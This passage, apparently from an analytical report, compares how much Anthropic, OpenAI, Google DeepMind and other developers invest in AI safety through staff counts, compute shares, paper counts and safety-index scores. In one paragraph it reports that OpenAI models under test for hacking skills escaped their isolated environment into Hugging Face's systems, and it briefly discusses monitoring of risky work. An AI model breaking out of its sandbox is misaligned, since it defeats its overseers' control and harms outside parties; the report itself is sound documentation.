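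The author replied that the newer version covers more organisations and that its method inflates the counts for early years. The newer version assumes every organisation has always been its current size, whereas the older one assumed steady growth from one person. These differences explain some of the revision, but the developers' figures still look low beside those of much smaller organisations. The analysis counts 50 people at the UK government's AI Security Institute and 31 at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, so METR would have more safety researchers than Google DeepMind. Small research groups often list everyone on a team page, while large companies rarely do, so the analysis probably misses more people at the companies.

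An undercount could change the order of the three developers only if it missed a larger share of safety staff at some than at others. If every figure were half the true number, the true counts would be 80 at Anthropic, 60 at Google DeepMind and 30 at OpenAI, and the ratios between them would be the same.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* covers governance staff less consistently. It counts ten each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic or Meta, and it omits xAI entirely. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to its uneven treatment of frontier developers and suggested counting all of them or none.

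The analysis also cannot show whether safety teams have grown or shrunk, because it assumes that each team's size is constant. Its figure for OpenAI is 15 safety researchers in every year from 2016, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of future AGI had left by August 2024. The field's reported growth of 21% a year comes mostly from new organisations, so it is weak evidence about hiring inside the developers.

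### OpenAI under three definitions

A narrow definition of safety staff covers people who research alignment and interpretability. A wider one adds people who test models for dangerous abilities or build safeguards, and the widest adds trust and safety, security and policy staff. The table applies all three definitions to OpenAI, using a workforce of 4,500.

| Definition | OpenAI safety staff | Safety staff share |
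|---|---|---|
| Narrow: alignment and interpretability | About 15 (2025 estimate) | 0.3% |
| Wider: adds evaluations and safeguards | About 200 (2026 testimony) | 4.4% |
| Widest: adds trust and safety, security and policy | More than 200; no count | Above 4.4% |

OpenAI has 13 times as many safety staff under the wider definition as under the narrower one. Kolter's figure of 200 fits the wider definition only roughly, because it also includes people who write model policy or carry out investigations.

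Part of the jump probably comes from the low starting count of 15. Five of the eight subteams and projects that OpenAI listed in 2026 fit the narrow definition, so 15 people would average only three for each. Two of the five cover interpretability, and the others cover automating alignment research, overseeing and controlling models, and preventing models from scheming or misreporting their reasoning. But even if OpenAI had 60 people in these areas, the wider count would still be more than three times as high.

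Under the widest definition, the share depends on how many people in ordinary corporate jobs count as safety staff. Counting another 200 people in trust and safety, security and policy would double OpenAI's share to 8.9%, but many of them would do work that any large internet company needs. A security engineer who prevents model theft reduces catastrophic risk, but also protects customer data and trade secrets.

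OpenAI's closure of its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 was widely reported but hardly changed the company's safety staff share. The team had seven people, or 3.5% of Kolter's 200, and they moved to other jobs in the company. The closure may still indicate something about OpenAI's priorities, and Intelligibberish treats it as evidence of neglect.

### How the ranking changes

The next table combines the available counts. The narrow figures, except xAI's, come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. OpenAI's wider figure comes from Kolter, and xAI and Z.ai reported their own figures.

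| Developer | Safety mission | Special legal form | Narrow count | Wider count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 40 | None published |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | No | 30 (a reader thought over 40) | None published |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 15 | About 200 |
| Meta | No | No | 5 | None published |
| xAI | No | No | At most 3 (2025) | 4 (2025) |
| Z.ai | No | No | None reported | 20–30 (2025); 10+ (2026) |

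The three companies with a safety mission have the most researchers on the narrow count. Meta has only five, despite being a far larger company than Anthropic or OpenAI. This supports the idea that mission matters, but Meta's group was new in 2025, and xAI is the only other conventional developer in the count.

On this count, Anthropic's 40 people are 2.7% of its workforce of 1,500, about eight times OpenAI's share of 0.3%. To match that share, OpenAI would need 120 alignment and interpretability researchers, or three-fifths of everyone Kolter counted. Error could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

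Google DeepMind has the founding mission but not the legal form. Subtracting 4,500 people at OpenAI and 1,500 at Anthropic from the pooled total of 11,000 leaves about 5,000 at Google DeepMind and xAI. If Google DeepMind employs 4,000 of them, its 30 safety researchers by the narrow count are 0.75% of its staff, more than twice OpenAI's share.

The wider definition reverses that order. OpenAI's share rises to 4.4%, and Google DeepMind would need 178 safety staff to match it. If Olson's 373 includes OpenAI's 200 and xAI's three, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have 170 between them. Anthropic has at least 40 of those, so Google DeepMind has at most 130, or 3.3% of its workforce. The order would still reverse if Google DeepMind's workforce were anywhere between 3,000 and 5,000.

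The definition of safety staff therefore determines whether the counts support the prediction that legal form protects safety spending. On the narrow count, Google DeepMind, a conventional company, ranks above OpenAI, which is under nonprofit control, contrary to the prediction. On the wider count, OpenAI ranks higher, as predicted. Both results are uncertain. OpenAI would match Google DeepMind on the narrow count with only 34 researchers instead of 15, and the wider count combines Kolter's number with a tally that may not include the same people.

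The narrow result is still a problem for the claim that legal form predicts investment in safety. Hansmann's argument about nonprofits implies that form should matter most for work that customers cannot observe, such as long-term alignment research, and OpenAI appears weakest there.

Anthropic probably leads on the wider count as well, but nobody has shown this. It would need 67 safety staff to match OpenAI's 4.4%, 27 more than its narrow count. Its safeguards and frontier red teams could easily account for those 27.

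The widest definition could put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users and OpenAI needs many people to handle abuse and security. If Anthropic had 100 people under the wider definition and 50 more in trust and safety, security and policy, while OpenAI had 200 and 300 more, Anthropic's share of staff would be higher on the wider definition (6.7% against 4.4%) but lower on the widest (10% against 11.1%). The widest definition would raise the figures for Google and Meta even more, since they run some of the world's largest consumer services. Because the widest count rises with the number of ordinary users a company has to police, it is a poor test of a mission centred on catastrophic risk.

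Counts based on dedicated teams also miss people who work on safety part of the time, a weakness acknowledged in the field analysis. If 200 other researchers at Anthropic spent a fifth of their time on safety, they would add 40 full-time equivalents and double the company's narrow count. A company that spreads safety work across its research teams will appear to invest less in safety than one that puts the same work in a separate department. This could hide an effect of mission, since a founder who wants everyone to care about safety may see less need for a separate department.

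### Uncertain workforce totals

Total headcounts are almost as uncertain as the numbers of safety staff. Olson wrote in *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety* that OpenAI had twice as many employees as Anthropic, but by Intelligibberish's figures it had three times as many. Both companies have been hiring quickly, so the ratios may differ because they date from different months. If OpenAI had 4,500 employees and Anthropic 2,250, Anthropic's share of safety staff on the narrow definition would fall from 2.7% to 1.8%, still more than five times OpenAI's. On the wider definition, Anthropic would need 100 safety staff instead of 67 to match OpenAI's share.

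The narrow shares also understate the companies' 2025 shares, because they divide safety staff estimates from 2025 by workforces from March 2026, when both companies were larger. The error is greater for whichever company grew faster.

Such comparisons also favour Google DeepMind. Google's existing sales organisation handles distribution for its Gemini models (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*), while OpenAI and Anthropic employ their own salespeople, which lowers their safety staff shares. If a fifth of OpenAI's employees worked in sales, excluding them would raise its safety staff share on the wider definition from 4.4% to 5.6%. Dividing by the number of research employees would avoid this problem, but none of these sources gives that number.

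### Where the companies are hiring

Job advertisements are public and offer some evidence of how the workforce will change. Denain and Hutcheson, writing for the research group Epoch AI, analysed open positions at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI, becoming the largest category at both companies. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

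Much of the growth was in technical jobs that help customers use AI in their businesses. These jobs rose from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI.

The study gives no separate share for safety. If it counted safety researchers under research, they made up at most 12% of Anthropic's openings and 7% of OpenAI's, though some safety jobs probably fall under engineering or policy. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings overall. About 50 of these were in research and about 200 in sales, roughly the number of safety staff Kolter said OpenAI had.

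Job openings are an imperfect guide to hiring because, as Denain and Hutcheson caution, one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. A team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet. A company that already has enough safety researchers would also advertise few safety jobs. Sales hiring doesn't necessarily take resources away from safety, since the revenue it brings in can pay for more researchers.

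Still, rapid growth makes it harder to maintain a high share of safety staff. In March, OpenAI planned to expand to 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, with most new jobs in product development, engineering, research and sales, according to Intelligibberish. If its safety staff stayed at 200 while its total staff grew by 3,500, their share would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%. To keep the share steady, OpenAI would have to put about 156 of the new employees into safety. If it hired in proportion to its job advertisements, only about 245 of the new employees would be researchers, and almost two-thirds of them would have to work on safety unless the company found safety staff elsewhere.

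Anthropic became more commercial, as OpenAI did, despite its founding mission. The share of its job openings that were in sales rose by 14 percentage points, compared with 10 at OpenAI, and ended higher. Its larger share of research openings suggests that it remains somewhat more focused on research, but research includes work on making models more capable. The prediction that founding choices persist would hold only if Anthropic kept increasing its safety staff about as fast as the rest of its staff, and nothing in its job advertisements suggests that it planned to.

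## Shares of computing power spent on safety

The share of computing power spent on safety is a good test of a company's priorities only if the company can move chips freely between uses, and Anthropic apparently can. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also states in the filing that demand has historically exceeded supply.

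### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026, proposes tracking how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a developer divides its computing power. In the week of July 13 to 20, safety research took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development (R&D), the Chinese technology site IT Home reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

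The total here is R&D computing power, which excludes the chips that answer customers' requests. Safety's share of all Anthropic's computing power must be lower, by an amount that depends on R&D's share. Gan found from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. Safety research would use about 4.4% of Anthropic's total if R&D took 73% of it, and 3% if R&D took half.

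One of Anthropic's two reasons for calling the 6% conservative is that it excludes work that makes models both safer and more capable. If such work used another 10% of R&D computing power and Anthropic counted half of it as safety, the share would rise from 6% to 11%. Nobody outside the company knows how much computing power this work uses.

The second omission is the computing power that runs safety classifiers, programs that screen for misuse. These run whenever customers use a model, so they need more computing power as sales grow. Excluding them makes the 6% a cleaner measure of research, but the figure then leaves out part of what Anthropic spends on safety.

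Anthropic also argues that its share of computing power spent on safety understates its safety effort, because safety research usually needs much less computing power than frontier training. This is plausible, since a team studying the internal workings of a finished model may need many researchers but few chips, while one large training run can occupy a data centre for weeks. Safety may therefore account for more than 6% of Anthropic's effort. But the same argument applies to every developer, so it gives no reason to expect Anthropic's share of computing power to be lower than a rival's.

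A single week is also a small sample. Suppose safety research uses 6 of 100 units of R&D computing power, and a training run that used 40 of them finishes. If the company then uses those 40 units to serve customers, safety research rises to 10% of R&D computing power while still using 6 units. Whether Anthropic was in the middle of a large training run in mid-July could therefore affect its figures as much as its priorities do. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down.

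### What the 12% measures

Anthropic published a second figure, 12%, and reports disagree about what it measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the computing power used for AI-led R&D, in which Claude does most of the work and people supervise. Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary for software developers, gives the same definition. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes 12% as the share of R&D computing power used for AI-driven research of any kind, which would not measure safety work.

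The first reading is more likely. IT之家 and Park both published within about a day of the release, while EconoTimes ran a short item five weeks later. Park's account is also by far the most detailed of the three, giving the period and the total for each figure. But IT之家 and Park are both secondary sources and could share a mistake, so the 12% should carry less weight than the 6%, which all three report.

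If the first reading is right, safety makes up a larger share of the research that Claude leads than of the research that people lead. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August. If that work also used 26% of R&D computing power, safety would have received 12% of the computing power for AI-led work and about 4% of the rest. The true split could differ, because a task that Claude leads may need far more or far fewer chips than one that a person leads.

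Either way, quoting the 12% as Anthropic's safety compute share would double the real figure.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known pledge of computing power for safety in July 2023. It promised 20% of what it had secured by then, over four years, to a new Superalignment team that would work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves.

The words "to date" made OpenAI's pledge much smaller than it sounds, because developers' computing power grows fast. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units in the first year and doubled its total each year, reaching 800 in the fourth. A team with a constant 20 units a year would have 20% of the company's computing power in the first year, 2.5% in the fourth, and 5.3% over all four years. If OpenAI meant 20 units in total over the four years, the team's overall share would be 1.3%.

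In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the computing power OpenAI promised it and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, said on leaving that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI closed the team that month.

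The team lasted only ten months, so OpenAI could have argued that a four-year pledge allows for a slow start. That defence is weaker because OpenAI refused the team's requests, and because its total computing power was growing rapidly, which made 20% of the 2023 amount easier to spare each month.

In 2023, OpenAI had a safety mission, was controlled by a nonprofit and had made a specific public promise of computing power for safety, yet it apparently did not provide that computing power. This is one of the few direct observations available on whether mission and legal form predict safety investment. OpenAI did hire a team, which fits the prediction that competition reduces a safety programme's computing power sooner than its staff. But this is one case, and it doesn't show that OpenAI gave safety less than a conventional company would have. Meta or xAI may have given less without making such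 a promise.

### What monitoring and a pause cost OpenAI

OpenAI's next prominent figure was also 20%, but it measures something else. In August 2026 the company described a new system that monitors its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra computing.

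A job that would have used 100 chips for a day now needs about 120, so monitoring accounts for 20/120, or about 17%, of the computing power used for that job. Its share of OpenAI's total depends on how much work the system covers. If the system covered a tenth of the company's workload before monitoring, it would add 2% to that workload. If it covered half, it would add 10%.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for good results) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them against attack. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August.

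Two events led to the pause. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On August 7, an unreleased model called Astra did so well on internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework.

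A two-week delay to a flagship model may have cost OpenAI more than a year of interpretability research does, but it would hardly change the share of computing power counted as safety work, because the delay itself uses no computing power. During the delay, OpenAI ran smaller training jobs and tested its safeguards. The tests would raise the safety share, and the training jobs would count as ordinary capability research.

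Gan's economic model shows that safety's share of computing power can be a misleading measure of investment in safety. In his main scenario, a developer puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. He assumes that research speed rises with the square root of the computing power used. If the developer halved capability research to 25% and gave the difference to customers, progress would slow to about 71% of its former speed, so six months of progress would take eight and a half months. Safety would still have 5% of all computing power, so that measure would not reflect the slowdown. Safety's share of research computing power would rise from 9% to 17%, which would look like a large increase in safety research even though the computing power spent on it had not changed.

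Neither the pause nor the monitoring is good evidence that nonprofit control raises safety investment. A conventional company whose models had broken into another firm's systems would also have had strong commercial reasons to stop, including lawsuits and possible new regulation. Anthropic, which also has a safety mission and a special legal form, said at the time that it did not need to slow down.

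### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The headline figures, 20% for OpenAI and 6% for Anthropic, are shares of different totals, so they don't show that OpenAI devotes more than three times as much to safety. The table illustrates this by applying all three percentages to one invented company. The company has 1,000 units of computing power today and uses 600 of them for R&D. It had 100 units in July 2023, and it monitors risky work that takes up 50 units.

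| Published percentage | Percentage of what | Units for safety | Share of all 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (Anthropic, 2026) | R&D computing power: 600 units | 36 | 3.6% |
| 20% (OpenAI's pledge, 2023) | Computing power secured by July 2023: 100 units | 20 | 2% |
| 20% (OpenAI's monitoring, 2026) | Work that the system covers: 50 units | 10 | 1% |

In this company, the smallest percentage represents the most computing power. That would change if monitoring covered 400 units of work instead of 50, because monitoring would then use 80 units, the largest amount.

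The percentages also describe different kinds of things. Anthropic's is an estimate of actual use in one week, OpenAI's was a pledge, and the monitoring figure is extra computing power that rises and falls with the amount of risky work a company does. A company that gave up its riskiest projects would become safer while using less computing power for monitoring.

### No figures to set beside Anthropic's

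Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers do not appear to have published a comparable share, though one could have been published and received little notice. Park writes that until Anthropic's release, outsiders could not check how many resources frontier companies put into safety research.

Existing figures on computing power are therefore not enough to test the predictions about mission and legal form. That would require figures from at least Google DeepMind and one company without a safety mission. OpenAI's overhead figure cannot be used because it is not a share of research computing power.

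For now, Anthropic's 6% can only be compared with a recommendation. Gan cites a 2024 paper in which the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on developers to devote at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. Budgets include salaries, and safety research depends more on people than on chips, so Anthropic's share of spending could be well above 6%, but it would have to be more than five times as high as 6% to reach a third.

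Even with more disclosures, safety's shares of total computing power would be hard to compare, because the totals could include or leave out chips in partners' clouds. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell models through the cloud services of companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the computing power behind those sales, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, did not. The developer may also be unable to move those chips to research. If a company used 40 of its 1,000 units for safety research and 200 of the 1,000 ran in a partner's cloud, its safety share would be 4% with those 200 units and 5% without them. Shares of R&D computing power, like Anthropic's, avoid this problem.

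### A proposal to log every workload

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) sets out a detailed plan for producing comparable figures. The plan is meant to let governments or companies slow AI progress by limiting the computing power used to make models more capable. That requires knowing how computing power is being used.

Each company would first build a database of everything its chips do, measured in GPU-hours (one hour of work by one AI chip). An entry for a research job would include who ran it, when, on what type of chip, and with which code and data. An entry for customer use would include the model and whether the company later trains on the conversations. An entry for a monitoring job would link to the work it monitors. OpenAI's 20% overhead would appear in the database as a number of GPU-hours out of a known total.

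The company would then convert all chip types to a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 equivalents, and use both AI and human judgment to sort the jobs into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities". Any job that makes models more capable counts as capabilities, even if it also makes them safer. The company would estimate idle chips separately.

The company would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and short descriptions of around 30 non-capabilities projects. It would choose the projects at random, giving larger ones a higher chance of selection, and an outside auditor would check the whole disclosure. Dean and Larsen want the figures to appear in documents where false statements carry a penalty. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks required under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and moving later to financial reports.

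They illustrate the result with invented numbers:

| Use of computing power | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the company trains on the results | 2% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

If all the non-capabilities research in this example were safety research, the company could truthfully report spending 4% of all its computing power on safety, 6% of its R&D computing power, or, with classifiers included, 8% of all its computing power. A standard reporting format would stop each company from choosing the figure it prefers.

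### Whether the comparison would be fair

Dean and Larsen designed their system to catch capability research, so it is less suited to measuring safety research, which is not the same as their non-capabilities category. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition that can leave some narrow product development out of the capabilities total. Under that definition, a company that improved its phone app could report more non-capabilities work without doing more for safety.

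A bigger problem is that mixed work is counted as capabilities. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than miss capability research. That makes sense for a speed limit, because companies would relabel their projects to get around it. But as a measure of safety investment, it favours companies that keep safety research apart from their products. Suppose two developers each use 10 units of computing power for safety. One uses 5 for pure safety research and 5 for mixed work, while the other uses 1 for pure safety research and 9 for mixed work. The first would report five times as much safety work as the second.

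This could distort a comparison by founding mission in the same way that counting only dedicated safety teams does. Reporting mixed work as a third category would largely solve the problem, and Anthropic could do this for the mixed work it left out of its 6%.

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to withstand companies with a strong motive to cheat, but argue that stricter auditing could hold the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to detect a fall in capabilities research from 66% of computing power to 20%, the change they use to illustrate a slowdown. But if the 6% means percentage points of total computing power, it is larger than the entire non-capabilities research category in their example. Auditors could then confirm that a company had slowed down without being able to tell whether it spent 2% or 6% of its computing power on safety.

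Westover and Sheffield also suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development if the boundary proves too hard to judge. All safety research would then count as capabilities. The rule would be simpler to enforce, but the figures would no longer contain any information about safety research.

The proposal would still be a large improvement on what exists now. If every developer kept such logs, an auditor could apply one definition of safety research to all of them and recalculate the shares whenever someone proposed a better definition, which is impossible with a single published percentage.

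### Who could check the figures

Anthropic argued in its release that "compute is among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). This holds better for total compute than for the share spent on safety. Gan notes that chips are easy to detect and count, and that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, because an outsider has to know what the experiment was for.

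Park says that to verify Anthropic's share, the company would have to publish its definitions of the categories along with the numbers, and an outsider would have to rerun the sorting on a random sample of jobs. Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations to monitor figures like these, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

A recent assessment suggests how much of developers' work the public might see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up research at the company, not how much goes to safety. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

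METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. An audit of safety computing power could similarly confirm a percentage without publishing a list of the projects behind it. Readers would then have to trust the auditor's view of what counts as safety research, the judgment most likely to differ between companies.

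## Published safety research and outside ratings

Developers disclose little about their staff and computing power, but they publish research papers and safety policies, which outsiders can count and grade. A company that puts more staff and computing power into safety should usually produce more safety research and stronger policies. This evidence is indirect, but unlike the computing figures, it covers all nine developers.

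### Safety's share of published research

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 blog post, estimates what share of three developers' published research is about safety. Its author collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's, going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. The author used Google's language model Gemini-Flash-3 to estimate from each title the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. An item counted as safety research if its safety probability rounded up to one. The author then fitted a curve to each company's share over time.

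Anthropic's share fell clearly, OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from around 2023, and that people judging only by today's output might rank it equal to OpenAI. If the shares reflected resources, Anthropic's decline would count against the prediction that founding choices persist.

But the shares may not reflect resources. The author considers the study's biggest fault to be that it counts every item equally, whether it is a post on a company's front page or an entry in an index of papers. OpenAI also seems to set a higher bar for a blog post than Anthropic does. Anthropic's safety research may not have shrunk, since the teams behind products such as its coding tool, Claude Code, may have started posting more.

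The samples are also small. OpenAI averaged about six posts a year, so reclassifying one would move a year's share by 17 percentage points. At Anthropic, which averaged about 17 posts a year, it would move the share by six points. Titles alone give a classifier little information, and the sample leaves out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company posts much of its safety work.

Secrecy may distort the shares even more, because developers leave much of their best capability research unpublished. Suppose a company runs 100 research projects, 10 of them on safety. If it publishes all 10 safety projects and 10 of the other 90, half of its publications are about safety. If it instead publishes 30 of the other 90, the share is a quarter, although its research is the same.

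All three companies have a safety mission, so the study cannot test whether mission matters. A test of legal form would compare Google DeepMind with the other two, but the author advises discounting that comparison because it compares papers with blog posts.

### Counts of safety papers

Using the raw number of safety papers avoids having to choose what to divide it by. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found 80 relevant papers by the same three developers, published from January 2022 to July 2024.

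The largest group, 31 papers, was about using human feedback better in training. Another 19 were about interpretability. Only one paper built deliberately misaligned models to study them, and none dealt with controlling a model that its developer cannot trust. Delaney and colleagues point out that training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also makes models more helpful to users. A developer with no safety mission would therefore have good reason to fund the most common kind of research in their sample.

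The count was incomplete. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the mapping, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that the count had missed about half of his company's interpretability papers. Delaney replied that the search found a paper only if the company's website linked to it or its title contained certain keywords. The researchers also counted some short research updates from Anthropic because Anthropic called them papers, while Google DeepMind had published similar work as blog posts, so a company can raise its count by calling its blog posts papers.

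The Future of Life Institute's newer count covers all nine developers. It uses a list that Zach Stein-Perlman compiled up to July 2025 and the institute extended to the end of May 2026. The list includes research that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI, and excludes model cards and papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
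|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From 2024 to 2025, Anthropic's count of safety papers nearly doubled, while OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's fell. The January study found that safety's share of publications fell at Anthropic and rose at the other two. Both results can be true, because a company's safety papers can increase while its other publications increase faster. But because the trend in safety investment depends on the method used to measure it, these results cannot show whether any of the companies is drifting from its mission.

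The gap between companies with and without a safety mission is much larger than any of these shifts. The three developers with a safety mission published 114 of the 127 papers, or 90%. Company size doesn't explain the gap, since Meta and Alibaba are far larger than Anthropic. Google DeepMind published 40 papers, slightly more than the average of 37 for Anthropic and OpenAI, so legal form makes no visible difference.

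Dividing the number of papers by workforce changes the companies' order. With the rough totals from the staff counts (1,500 people at Anthropic, 4,500 at OpenAI and perhaps 4,000 at Google DeepMind), Anthropic published about 31 papers per thousand employees, Google DeepMind 10 and OpenAI 6. The three companies were in the same order in the narrow count of safety researchers. This agreement is weaker support than a match between independent measures would be, because the person who made those staff estimates partly relied on the companies' research output.

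Stein-Perlman calls counting papers crude because it ignores their quality. In his *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, he adds that a smaller company deserves more credit for the same output, but that size is too hard to measure. He also argues that output mostly shows whether good researchers want to work at a company. If he is right, the paper counts support the idea that a safety mission attracts motivated staff, but are weaker evidence of how much money or computing power a company's leaders give up for safety.

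### How the AI Safety Index works

The January study recommends the Future of Life Institute's index as a much better version of the same exercise. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode.

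Each reviewer gave companies letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on down to 0 for an F. A plus or minus raised or lowered the number by about 0.3. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

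| Developer | Safety mission | Special legal form | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | No | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | No | No | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | No | No | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | No | No | 0.33 | No |

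Even Anthropic earned only a C+. Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. None scored above a D+ in that domain.

The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey also received the five highest scores. Answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, but if reviewers weighted those equally, it could add at most 0.07 to a company's overall score. More likely, companies that disclose more score higher throughout because reviewers can only give credit for what they can see. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not answer the survey. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor practice.

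### Comparing the scores by form and mission

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two PBCs, average 2.47, while the other seven companies average 0.93. If every ranking were equally likely regardless of legal form, the chance of these two taking the top two places would be 1 in 36, because nine companies form 36 pairs.

But the other seven include three Chinese companies and a French one, which work under different laws and norms. Only five of the nine are US-owned: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Five companies form ten pairs, so the same result among them would have a 1 in 10 chance and would be weak evidence.

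The three companies with a safety mission, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, take the top three places. By chance, this would happen once in 84 times among all nine companies and once in 10 among the five US-owned ones. If xAI also counts as mission-founded, the group ranks first, second, third and seventh. A random group of four would have a sum of ranks at least that low once in 18 times.

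| Group | Group's average | Average of the rest | Chance among all nine | Chance among the five US-owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBCs | 2.47 | 0.93 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 10 |
| Safety mission, without xAI | 2.32 | 0.75 | 1 in 84 | 1 in 10 |
| Safety mission, with xAI | 1.90 | 0.77 | 1 in 18 | 2 in 5 |

If the group includes xAI, Meta is the only US-owned company outside it, and Meta scores higher than xAI, so we can learn almost nothing from comparing the US companies.

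The two averages don't separate the effect of mission from that of legal form, so the comparison again depends on Google DeepMind, which has the mission but not the form. It scores 1.26 points above the average of the six companies with neither and 0.46 points below the average of the two PBCs. On these figures, mission appears to matter almost three times as much as form.

Grouping xAI with Google DeepMind reverses that result. The two companies average 1.33, which is 0.56 above the remaining five companies and 1.14 below the PBCs, so legal form then appears to matter about twice as much as mission. xAI was founded for scientific discovery, which supports the first calculation.

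OpenAI's operating company became a PBC in October 2025, so its ratings before and after the change can also be compared. Its score from the Future of Life Institute rose from 2.10 in the July 2025 edition to 2.31 in the December edition. Google DeepMind's score rose more over the same months, from 1.76 to 2.08, with no change of legal form, so OpenAI's improvement probably had little to do with its new status. This is a weak test, because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI both before and after the change.

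### Legal form is part of the score

A more basic problem with using the index as evidence about legal form is that legal form counts towards the score. One of the four indicators in the governance domain, "Company Structure & Mandate", measures whether a company's legal setup lets it put safety ahead of profit, and the Future of Life Institute gives PBC status as an example of a mechanism that does. A PBC can therefore score higher than a conventional corporation even if the two treat safety identically.

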